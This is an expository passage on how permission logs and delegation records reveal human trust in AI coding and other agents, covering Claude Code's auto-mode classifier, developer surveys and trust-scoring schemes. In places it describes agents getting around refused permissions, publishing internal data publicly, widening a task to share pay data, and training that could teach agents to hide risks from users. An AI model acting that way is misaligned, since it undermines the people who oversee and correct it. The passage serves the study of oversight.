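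The 89% also does not account for false alarms. A check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but would be useless. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, but this figure does not show how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

The classifier missed some attacks too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic used Apollo's findings to strengthen the check, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure is an error rate for everyday work.

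Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has a different weakness. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The result also depends on what the safety systems flag. If they flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode falls even if the mode prevents no harm.

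### What developers say they do

Surveys can show some of the reasons behind an approval. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

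They checked some requests more carefully than others. About three quarters (76.6%) took more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and almost all were more willing to grant read-only access. 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A reviewer who averages all requests would miss these differences. If Sami approves 99 requests to read files in one second each and spends two minutes on a request to delete a folder, his average of about two seconds looks careless, even though he took time over the request that most needed it.

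Time pressure also affected approvals. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing. The same person said they trusted the tool, "but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that learns from past approvals which prompts to leave out would turn a week of tired approvals into standing permission that nobody deliberately gave.

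Refusals can be equally unclear. After one developer refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in another way, and he could not tell whether it still respected the limits he had tried to set. Suppose Sami refuses to let an agent open his password file. He may want it to find a way to finish without the passwords, or to give up on anything that needs them. The log entry is the same either way, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent's next step followed his decision or got around it.

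Asking people to set rules in advance does not necessarily solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' own rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than approval of each action or review by a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

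### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A developer supervises both the code that an agent writes and the actions it takes while writing it. The finished code may show no trace of an action such as reading a password file. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how they supervised both the code and the actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. A record of thorough code reviews is therefore weak evidence that someone also examined the permission prompts.

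People who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they reported no greater use of safeguards. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which might increase both awareness of problems and approval without close review.

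Autonomy also depended much more on the person than on the kind of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they reported, and differences between activities such as testing and planning for only 2.1%. John Lee's plant operators also leaned consistently towards either automatic or manual control. If Sami lets his agent run freely and his colleague does not, the difference may come more from the two of them than from their agents or tasks. The remaining 70% of the variation includes differences in how each developer treats particular activities, so individual developers may still take the activity into account even though its average effect is small.

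Developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason. The number of interventions therefore mostly measures misunderstandings, and it may fall because the developer has learned to write clearer instructions.

These answers are self-reports, and approving a familiar action without close review can be sensible. Wu and colleagues also did not ask about allow-rules, which remove some prompts. Logs could correct memory errors, but only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

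### Delegating without trusting

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said about delegation with what they did. Twenty professionals at a large technology company, from designers to data scientists, had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, all using the same coding agent. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same data it then used for the prediction. This is like defining "likely to leave" as working long hours and then predicting it from working hours. Such a model appears highly accurate but does not predict who will leave.

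Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this error without noticing it. Four of them were experts in data science by the study's measure.

Before the task, participants rated how involved they usually are when they work with an agent, from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (full human involvement). Two researchers later used the same scale to rate what each participant actually did. Novices rated themselves 1.08 points higher on average than the researchers did, while the experts' average was within 0.12 of the researchers'. One designer gave himself a 4 but sent only two prompts during the task and received a 2. His work contained every required part, but he could not answer any of the questions about how it worked. The self-ratings referred to people's usual work, so some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar task. Even so, people's accounts of who led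 the work were again unreliable, as in Anthropic's trial with analysts.

The more involved participants were, the less of the task they finished (a correlation of −0.59) and the better they understood it (0.73). Participants who had more trust beforehand were more confident in the work (0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid than that of the others.

Two participants show why delegation cannot be used as a measure of trust. The designer with the lowest trust score handed much of the work to the agent because she lacked the knowledge to do it herself: "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." A data scientist with one of the highest trust scores guided the agent closely because he did not know the dataset. Ranking the two by how much they delegated would reverse their order of trust. Unlike Lee and Moray's operators, the designer could not do the work by hand,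 so her decision to delegate could not reflect her low trust.

Ma and colleagues studied twenty people from one company, too few to establish how common such cases are, and they present their findings as hypotheses. They also could not fully separate trust from expertise, because the experts tended to be more trusting and only one participant had high expertise and low trust.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

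Anthropic and some of its critics interpret the shift away from individual approvals differently. Anthropic argues that good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that a stream of approval requests works badly, but argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill people need to intervene.

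The argument starts from Bainbridge's observation that operators lose practice when automation does the work, and so are least prepared when it fails. An agent's user has to follow a long plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee its consequences, often while doing something else. Approval becomes routine, and the user does less of the work that would keep their knowledge fresh, so they become less able to spot the next error.

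Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could change the agents. Developers often train and evaluate systems using signals from users, including approvals. Suppose tired users approve a risky plan 90% of the time when the agent's summary mentions the risk, and 97% of the time when it doesn't. Training that counts approval as success would favour leaving the risk out. Users would then find it even harder to notice risks, and the approval rate would rise as oversight got worse.

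Anthropic's tester study supports the claim that attention fades within a session. It does not test whether people lose skills over months, and the evidence for that is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and on developers' own accounts. Their feedback loop is plausible, but they do not demonstrate it in a working agent.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts and expects the person to authorise it. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The increase in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users could mean that those users have adapted successfully, but the figures do not measure whether they stop the actions that most need stopping. The tester study does not settle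 this either, because its participants were answering prompts rather than watching an agent run. A direct test would plant the same dangerous action in both situations and compare how often people catch it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, checking the record for signs of failing attention. Review time might fall while the approval rate stays constant, or a reviewer might stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are more informative than an approval rate, though review time can also fall because people read familiar requests faster without missing anything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer who knows that their employer times each approval can wait ten seconds without reading the request.

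### When an automatic check replaces the prompt

Permission prompts are now disappearing from many records. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automatic check as a preview in March, and all users had access by July. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set another default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

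In auto mode, the classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, manual prompts return.

| | July, manual approval | September, auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that need a decision | 200 | 200 |
| Sami approves | 194 | 0 |
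| Sami refuses | 6 | 0 |
| The check allows | – | 198 |
| The check blocks | – | 2 |
| Sami interrupts the agent | 4 | 4 |

Sami made 200 decisions about single actions in July and none in September. He has given the agent far more authority, but he may have done so only by leaving a new default in place. A default is not a recorded decision, so by the definition used here he has not delegated anything new. If a reviewer saw a sudden jump in trust in mid-August, it would reflect the timing of Anthropic's release.

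The log loses Sami's six refusals, which may have been his clearest objections, and the time he took over each decision. The missing approvals matter less if he was giving them out of habit. The log still records his interruptions, and some rarer events become more informative. For example, switching back to manual approval requires him to act against the default, so it is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than another click on "approve".

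Any prompts that still appear are no longer comparable with the earlier ones, because they are more likely to come up in sessions where the check has already blocked several actions. A lower approval rate in September would therefore not show that Sami had become stricter. A copy of his settings file could also list permissions that were not in force at the time, because auto mode ignores very broad allow-rules, such as one for every Python command, but leaves them in the file. Those rules apply again as soon as he changes mode.

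The automatic check adds information about the agent that the old log lacked. If Sami approved a dangerous command in July, the log didn't mark it as dangerous. In September, each block records something the agent tried to do. Within Anthropic, for example, the check stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. Such entries could help a reviewer judge the agent's capability and compare it with the user's trust. But they depend on the check's classifier as well as the agent. If the number of blocks in Sami's log rises from two to five a month, the agent may have become less careful, Sami may have given it riskier work, or Anthropic may have changed the check.

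## Proposals for recording delegation and revocation

Claude Code's permission log exists because the agent had to ask before acting, and it was not designed to show how much people trust the agent. Several recent proposals set out what such records should contain, but most come from computer security and aim to let investigators trace what an agent did with its authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and rejected plans, and deployers to protect the logs from tampering. This guidance is not binding, and its list covers the agent's decisions but not those of the person who gave it authority.

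### Delegation as evidence of trust

There appears to be no published method for judging calibration, in Lee and See's sense, from a person's series of delegations and revocations. The closest proposal is *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026). It compares participants' trust in an AI with how far they intended to delegate to it, across 392 trials. Participants chose to verify the AI's work in 230 trials, rejected its help in 114 and delegated fully in 48. The paper counts trust ratings of 3 and 4 as high and 0 to 2 as low. Its figures give the following breakdown.

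| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegated fully** | 45 | 3 |
| **Kept control (verified or rejected)** | 172 | 172 |

Full delegation was strong evidence of high trust, since 45 of the 48 cases came with a high trust rating. Keeping control was almost no evidence either way, because those cases were split evenly between high and low trust. If the same held for permission logs, a reviewer could learn more from the permissions Sami grants than from his refusals. But the participants only said what they intended to do, and they might have acted differently with real work at stake.

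OPTIMo and the CRiDiT chatbot of Ding and colleagues do estimate trust from what people actually do, but neither handles standing permissions.

### Why ordinary logs cannot assign actions to delegations

To judge a delegation, a reviewer needs to know what the agent did under it. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that ordinary records cannot generally show this. An audit log lists who did what, to which file and when, and a trace adds which program call caused which other calls, but neither records which delegation authorised an action.

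In one of their examples, the same agent takes five actions for the same user within a short time, and each action belongs to a separate trace.

| Action | Tool | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a document | Documents | 1 |
| Searches the sales channel | Chat | 2 |
| Reads another document | Documents | 3 |
| Posts a draft summary | Chat | 4 |
| Writes a report | Documents | 5 |

The log is consistent with one job if an investigator groups the actions by time, two jobs if they are grouped by tool, and five if they are grouped by trace.

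The general proof applies to any log with at least two actions and two active delegations. The actions can be divided between the delegations in more than one way, and because the log has no field for delegations, its contents are the same for every division. A reader therefore cannot work out the right division from the log. Five actions, for example, can be divided between two delegations in 2⁵ − 2 = 30 ways if each delegation covers at least one action.

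Mishra and Sharad also give a shorter example with six actions, but both of its groupings put the same three actions together, so it does not show the problem. The proof does not depend on that example.

The proof assumes that nothing in the log reveals the delegation and that every division is possible. In practice, an investigator may know that only one delegation was active that morning, or that one of the two did not permit chat. Such facts can rule out most of the 30 divisions, or all but one. Matching actions to delegations is hardest when an agent does several jobs at once with similar permissions.

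Recording which task each action belonged to matters for a review of trust because the reviewer needs to connect errors with decisions to delegate or revoke. Suppose Sami's agent deletes a file by mistake while working on two tasks, and he then revokes its permission for one of them. If the deletion belonged to that task, his revocation looks like a response to the error. Otherwise, he may have revoked the wrong permission or had a different reason.

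### A gateway that labels each action

Mishra and Sharad propose recording which delegation each action belongs to when the action occurs. A program called a gateway sits between the agent and its tools. When a person delegates a task, the gateway creates an identifier and links it to that person's verified identity and the time. It attaches the identifier to every tool call the agent makes for the task. If the agent delegates part of the work to another agent, the new delegation also includes the identifier of the delegation it came from, so an investigator can find all the related actions with one query. The gateway translates each tool's own commands into a few common verbs, such as "read", "write" and "share". If it cannot match a call to a delegation, it marks the call as unknown.

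A session number would not serve the same purpose, because one delegation can run over several sessions if the agent has to retry, and each additional agent may start its own session.

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to find out how badly ordinary logs perform. Grouping actions by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's actions when an agent worked in several tools in parallel, and 4% when it made many retries. The median delegation was spread over 35 and 55 unconnected chains of calls, respectively.

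Grouping by time recovered all of a delegation's actions in the median case. But a method that put every action into one large group would do that too, and the paper does not report how many actions each method assigned to the wrong delegation. Two of the worst figures also belong to different methods in the text than in the results table, so the ranking is uncertain.

The gateway supplied both the identifiers and the correct answers, so its perfect score follows from its design, as Mishra and Sharad acknowledge, and is not an experimental finding. The score also covers only actions that pass through the gateway, and about a fifth of actions in the simulation did not. The test on real tool calls was small, at about 70,000 events, but it suggests that the method adds little overhead. The average log entry grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway delayed 95% of calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds.

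Reviewers can also use the identifier to see when an agent does more than the person intended. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales file and searches customer records, but then opens a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a large chat channel. All four actions carry the same identifier, with no new approval among them. A reviewer could therefore see that the agent's activity had expanded without a new decision by the user, and would not mistake the expansion for growing trust.

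### A delegation record, field by field

Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a common architecture for systems of agents in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* and include a sample delegation record. The proposal is a draft, and they acknowledge that they have not evaluated it at scale. In the sample, a user asks for an incident summary and advice on what to do next. A planning agent delegates the summary to a second agent.

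| Question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Which delegation is this? | del-002, under the parent delegation del-001 |
| Which request does it serve? | The identifier of the user's original request |
| Who delegated? | The planning agent |
| To whom? | The summary agent |
| For what? | Generating a case summary |
| Which actions may it take? | Read the case, generate a summary |
| Which actions may it not take? | Modify the case, use an external network |
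| Which data may it use? | One case file |
| How much may it spend? | 12,000 tokens (units of text) and $1.50 |
| What must it do? | Keep a full record of its sources and steps, encrypt temporary data |
| When is the delegation valid? | From 17:12:10 to 17:17:10 |
| How can someone revoke it? | Through a named revocation channel |

The limits tighten as authority passes down. The user allows $2.00 and sets a deadline of 18:00, while the summary agent gets $1.50 and five minutes. Under AOS rules, an agent cannot delegate more authority, money or time than it has.

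The delegator in this record is a program, so a reviewer has to follow the identifiers back to the user's request to find a human decision. Counting records would be misleading. If the planning agent split the work among ten agents, the log would gain ten delegations from one user request.

AOS also specifies that a revocation invalidates every delegation under the revoked one, and that the system then stops new work and cancels or contains work in progress. The log records how long the revocation took to spread and which actions finished before it reached them. These details matter because an agent can continue after the one that delegated to it has changed its plan, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. Their survey also describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains.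 Activity after a revocation is therefore weak evidence that the person changed their mind and restored the permission.

### What a review of trust would add

An access-control record needs to show what an agent may do, but someone reviewing trust also needs to know what else the person could have done and why they decided as they did. The four extra fields below are suggestions based on the ambiguous cases in earlier chapters, and nobody has tested them as a set. The entries continue the example in which Anna revokes her bill-paying program's permission in May.

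| Extra field | Anna's entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks offered but not delegated | 6 of 30 bills in April, all handwritten | Whether she delegates everything or selects |
| Reason for the revocation | "It paid the electricity bill twice" | Whether an error or something unrelated prompted it |
| Default in force | Ask before each payment | Whether she chose the standing permission or just left a setting alone |
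| Later outcome | Double payment on 2 May, which Anna noticed on 9 May | Whether there was an error, and when she could have known |

The field *Tasks offered but not delegated* lets a reviewer calculate what share of the offered tasks the user delegated. Without it, Anna's 24 delegated bills could be all of her bills or a small share of them. The field still omits anything she never showed the program, such as a bill she paid in cash.

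*The reason for a revocation* is the easiest field to add and the least reliable. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial did not mention the agent when they explained choices it had influenced, so people's stated reasons can leave out important causes. A short list of reasons to choose from, including "no particular reason", would at least distinguish a revocation prompted by a change of bank from one prompted by a double payment. In a related case, Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust*, a vendor's documentation, describes a system that already records who manually changed an agent's trust score, when and why.

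Recording *the default in force* would have explained why Sami's approvals suddenly disappeared when auto mode became the default. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* gives a separate reason to record it. Mateescu argues that delegation is legitimate only if users can decide what they delegate and can change or withdraw it, and counts authority that arises from default settings as a failure of authorisation. The argument is conceptual, but a log can easily record whether authority came from a user's decision or a default setting.

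*The later outcome* has to be a new entry, because overwriting the old one would hide what Anna knew when she decided. It also needs two dates, because she could not have responded to the error before 9 May.

### Records that change an agent's authority

In some designs, an agent's record helps determine how much authority it gets next. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a general framework for this, covering delegation by people and by AI agents. It defines trust calibration much as Lee and See do, and adds that delegators must judge their own ability, since they could do the task themselves. This agrees with Lee and Moray's finding about self-confidence.

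Tomašev and colleagues want oversight to depend on the task as well as on the agent's capability. An agent that drafts an email needs less supervision than one that sends it, because sending is irreversible. Tasks whose results are easy to verify require less trust than open-ended research, where checking takes a lot of work. The framework is useful for deciding what to record about a task, but it does not combine these considerations into a single formula.

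Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, gives a more specific rule. Before each action, the system decides how much assurance the action requires. For example, the agent might act alone, prepare a draft for a person to confirm, or wait for a person's authorisation. A failed check immediately raises the requirement by one level. The requirement falls again only after the agent's pass rate has stayed high for a set number of evaluations. The proposal is one person's Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops internet standards, and is not itself a standard. It is dated 24 August 2026 and expires on 25 February 2027.

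Suppose there are only two levels, and an agent may act alone whenever it has passed its last ten checks. If the checks are independent, an agent that passes 95% of them will act alone about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

| Checks passed | Share of time the agent acts alone |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% |

Zagarella defends the rule by arguing that missing a safety problem usually does more harm than some extra checking. That is a reasonable default, but it does not hold for every task. Mara loses an average of 6 minutes per complaint to failures by her 90% reliable agent. If she can catch those failures with a 2-minute check, she should check every reply, even during the 35% of the time when the agent may act alone under the rule. If a check takes 8 minutes, she should check none, but under the rule she would still have to confirm about two thirds of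 the replies. Zagarella does advise adjusting the waiting period to the severity of the consequences.

The draft also needs to clarify what happens after a single failure. One passage says that the requirement must rise, while another says that nothing changes as long as the pass rate stays between two thresholds. An agent that fails one check in 20 could meet both conditions.

Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a similar system. Every agent starts with permission only to read and list data. A score from 0 to 100, based on the agent's last 50 actions, determines whether it moves up through three further tiers.

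| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with people reviewing anomalies |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with a later audit |

To move up, the agent must stay at least 5 points above the bottom of the next tier for all 50 actions. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a minimum or the system detects an attempt to inject malicious instructions. AWS also mixes in artificial cases with known correct behaviour to test the agent. The post gives no results, so it doesn't show that the system grants the right amount of authority.

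### The agent's score and the person's trust

AWS defines the "trust gap" as the distance between what an agent could do and what its operator trusts it to do. But its system changes only the agent's score and permissions, so an operator may still distrust an agent that has moved from "supervised" to "trusted". The definition also leaves out overtrust.

In Lee and See's terms, a score like this is an estimate of capability. A reviewer could compare it with the operator's trust if it were independent of the operator's decisions, but in AWS's system the share of proposed actions that operators reject limits the agent's safety score. If they reject 30%, the safety score cannot exceed 70. Safety makes up 20% of the total, so an otherwise perfect agent would score 94 (80 + 0.2 × 70). That is enough to stay in the top tier, but entering it requires 96.

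Distrustful operators could therefore keep a capable agent's score low, which would then seem to justify their distrust. Tired operators would cause the opposite error if they approved 97% of requests without reading them, because the limit would then be 97 and would hardly affect the score.

A trust score can also change when the agent and people's opinion of it stay the same. Under Nomotic's default settings, an idle agent's score drifts from 0.8 back to a neutral 0.5 in about 30 hours. An agent that nobody used over a weekend could start Monday with a lower score, even if its operator trusted it as much as on Friday. This drift may be a sensible precaution, but a reviewer should not treat it as a fall in the operator's trust.

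One remedy is to log the system's recommendation separately from the human decision. Sato's Internet-Draft on progressive trust has separate log entries for a change in an agent's score, a recommendation about its authority and the application of that recommendation. It also includes a requirement for human approval. If the system recommends more authority for Mara's agent and she declines, the log would show that her judgment differed from the agent's score. If the system promotes the agent automatically, Mara has made no decision, so the promotion is not a delegation by her and does not indicate how much she trusts the agent.

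### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

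Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act does not require anyone to measure whether those people rely on the system too much. Its general logging duty also does not require a delegation record like Sharma and Shah's, so a system could comply without recording why someone revoked a permission or which default was in force.

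The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Programs that only write code or pay household bills will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

### Privacy and surveillance

A record detailed enough to explain someone's decisions also reveals a great deal about that person. Mishra and Sharad's gateway does not need to store prompts or document contents, but file names, tools and times may be enough to show that an employee asked an agent about a medical claim or contacted a union. The extra fields for a trust review would add the employee's reasons and the work they chose not to delegate.

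Sharma and Shah acknowledge the risk and recommend keeping identifiers separate from protected content, encrypting the evidence, limiting how long organisations keep it, and restricting who can read it. They also suggest keeping full records only for high-impact actions and a sample of the rest.

Sampling protects privacy but can make the record less useful for a trust review. If Sami approves 200 actions in a month and revokes authority four times, a random 10% sample would contain about 20 approvals and miss all four revocations about two thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A better compromise would be to keep every revocation, sample the approvals and record the sampling rate.

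Mitchell and colleagues' objection about workplace surveillance is harder to answer, because it concerns what an employer does with the record. Mishra and Sharad's proposal shows how such monitoring could penalise good judgment. They describe a dishonest employee who hides a large operation by splitting it into many small delegations, and suggest treating an unusually high rate of short-lived delegations as a warning sign. But a careful employee who gives an agent only the permission it needs for each task would produce the same pattern. If that drew the security department's attention, the employee might start granting broad permissions to avoid suspicion.

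An employer could reduce this danger by letting employees see and correct their own records, and by keeping the records out of performance reviews. Reporting results for a whole team would also help, although it would hide the differences between people that a review of individual trust depends on. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, and it will require employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work. An employer that used AI to grade its staff on their permission logs could therefore have to keep logs of the grading system as well.

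## How to review a trust trajectory, step by step

The proposals for delegation records specify what to store, but not how to judge someone's trust from the stored entries. The six steps below are one possible procedure. They combine Lee and See's concepts with the break-even rule and the takeover experiments, and nobody has yet tried them on real logs.

1. List every task that the person could have delegated, including those they kept.
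2. Split the tasks by function and period.
3. Estimate the system's reliability for each group, with an interval that shows the uncertainty.
4. Compare each estimate with the break-even reliability for that kind of task.
5. Check whether delegation followed changes in reliability, and how late.
6. Look for causes other than trust.

In this invented example, Tara maintains software for a mail-order company and works with a coding agent for eight weeks. Some of her tasks are routine edits, such as correcting an error message. Others are database migrations, which change how a database stores information, for example by splitting a column of full names into first and last names. A faulty migration can damage customers' records.

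### A total that looks calibrated

In weeks 5 to 8, Tara delegated 106 of 120 tasks (88%), up from 53% in weeks 1 to 4. The agent completed 96 of those 106 correctly (91%), which is above the break-even reliability for both edits (85.7%) and migrations (90%). A reviewer who saw only these totals might conclude that she had learned how good the agent was and now trusted it about as much as it deserved.

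One mistake here is to expect the percentage delegated to match the percentage reliability. As Mara's complaints showed, the best share to delegate can be 0% or 100% at almost any level of reliability. The other mistake is to combine edits with migrations.

The list in the first step has to include the tasks Tara did herself. An agent's log usually omits these, but a reviewer may find them in the company's task tracker or its code history. Only tasks she could have delegated belong on the list. If the agent had no access to the database for a week, that week's migrations don't belong on it.

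The second step gives this table.

| Period | Task | Could have delegated | Delegated | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 | Edits | 100 | 60 | 57 |
| Weeks 1–4 | Migrations | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Weeks 5–8 | Edits | 100 | 90 | 86 |
| Weeks 5–8 | Migrations | 20 | 16 | 10 |

A reviewer should choose the groups before looking at the results. If each way of dividing the log has a 5% chance of a false alarm, trying 20 unrelated ways gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The periods should follow the calendar or a known event, such as an update to the agent.

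### Estimating reliability

The agent's success rate on 16 migrations is only an estimate of its reliability on such work. A *95% interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. The simplest method takes the success rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of tasks. For 3 successes in 4, that gives a range from 33% to 117%, which is impossible. The *Wilson interval* works better with small numbers:

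[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For the migrations of weeks 5 to 8, p is 0.625 and n is 16. The part before the ± sign is 0.745, the part after it is 0.266, and the divisor is 1.240. The interval runs from (0.745 − 0.266)/1.240, or 38.6%, to (0.745 + 0.266)/1.240, or 81.5%.

| Group | Success rate | 95% interval | Break-even | Time gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
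| Edits, weeks 1–4 | 95.0% | 86.3–98.3% | 85.7% | +390 minutes |
| Migrations, weeks 1–4 | 75.0% | 30.1–95.4% | 90.0% | −180 minutes |
| Edits, weeks 5–8 | 95.6% | 89.1–98.3% | 85.7% | +620 minutes |
| Migrations, weeks 5–8 | 62.5% | 38.6–81.5% | 90.0% | −1,320 minutes |

The formula assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently. If a single wrong setting caused three of the failed migrations, the 16 results contain less information than 16 independent results would, and the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

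### Comparing it with break-even

As with Mara's complaints, a successful edit saves 10 minutes and a failed one loses 60. A successful migration saves 30 minutes and a failed one loses 270, so the break-even reliability is 270/300, or 90%.

In weeks 5 to 8, the whole interval for migrations lies below 90%. Tara lost 1,320 minutes (6 × 270 − 10 × 30) by delegating migrations without a check, more than twice what she saved on edits. Doing everything by hand would have taken her 700 fewer minutes over those four weeks, even though her totals looked well calibrated.

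Three of the four delegations in weeks 1 to 4 succeeded, but four is too few to judge Tara's decisions. The interval for reliability includes values at which delegating a migration would be a bad mistake and values at which it would be worthwhile. A reviewer therefore cannot call those four delegations misuse, or call Tara's decision to keep the other 16 disuse.

The 90% figure assumes that Tara never gets a migration wrong by hand. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends periodically testing people's decisions without the system, which would check that assumption. Suppose Tara gets one migration in ten wrong by hand and loses the same 270 minutes each time. Her errors then lose an average of 27 minutes per migration, and the break-even reliability falls to 81%. The interval just reaches that figure,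 so the evidence of misuse would still be strong but no longer conclusive.

As with Mara's agent, a check could still make delegation worthwhile. If the check caught every failure in time, delegating would save an average of 18.75 minutes per migration (0.625 × 30), minus the time the check takes.

### How late did she respond?

The share of migrations Tara delegated rose from 20% to 80% between the two periods, although the agent's success rate on them did not clearly change. Her trust may have carried over from the edits, where the agent had succeeded 57 times out of 60, as trust carried over between tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

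A weekly breakdown shows how she responded to the failures that followed. She had five migrations each week.

| Week | Delegated | Succeeded | Successes since week 5 | 95% interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 of 5 | 37.6–96.4% | 150 minutes |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 7 of 10 | 39.7–89.2% | 450 minutes |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 9 of 14 | 38.8–83.7% | 480 minutes |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 10 of 16 | 38.6–81.5% | 240 minutes |

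By the end of week 6, the interval lay entirely below break-even. Tara delegated only slightly less in week 7 and then revoked the agent's standing permission for migrations early in week 8. Her response went in the right direction but came more than a week late, and 720 of the 1,320 lost minutes fell in weeks 7 and 8. The delay alone does not show that her trust was slow to change, because choices can lag behind trust, as in Gao and Lee's model.

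Whether a delegation counts as misuse depends on what the person could have known at the time. The week 5 delegations could be explained as a trial, although trying two migrations would have risked less than trying five. By week 7, that explanation is no longer convincing.

Tara did not need a 95% interval to act sooner, because a decision about the next migration depends on her best estimate, which after week 5 was 7 successes in 9, or 78%. The stricter standard protects her from a reviewer who might mistake bad luck for bad judgment. Recalculating the interval every week also makes it more likely to fall below break-even at some point by chance, so a reviewer should be cautious about a narrow result such as 89.2%.

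### Other reasons to revoke

Irlenbusch (2026) points out in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, that we cannot infer calibration from delegation alone. Before attributing Tara's revocation to lost trust, a reviewer should work out what else could have caused it and what other traces each cause would leave.

| Possible cause | What the reviewer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Failed migrations | Tara learned of the failures before she revoked, and delegated as many edits as before |
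| A lighter workload | She kept more edits as well |
| Higher stakes | A busy sales period began, or the remaining migrations affected more important data |
| More self-confidence | She had taken a course on databases, or had done several migrations well by hand |
| Pressure from a manager | Her colleagues revoked similar permissions in the same week |

Suppose Tara delegated 23 of 25 edits in week 8. A lighter workload would then be an unlikely explanation, but higher stakes and greater self-confidence would still be possible, because either could affect migrations alone. For example, if a sales period doubled the time lost to a failure to 540 minutes, the break-even reliability would rise to 94.7%, and Tara could have good reason to revoke the permission without trusting the agent any less.

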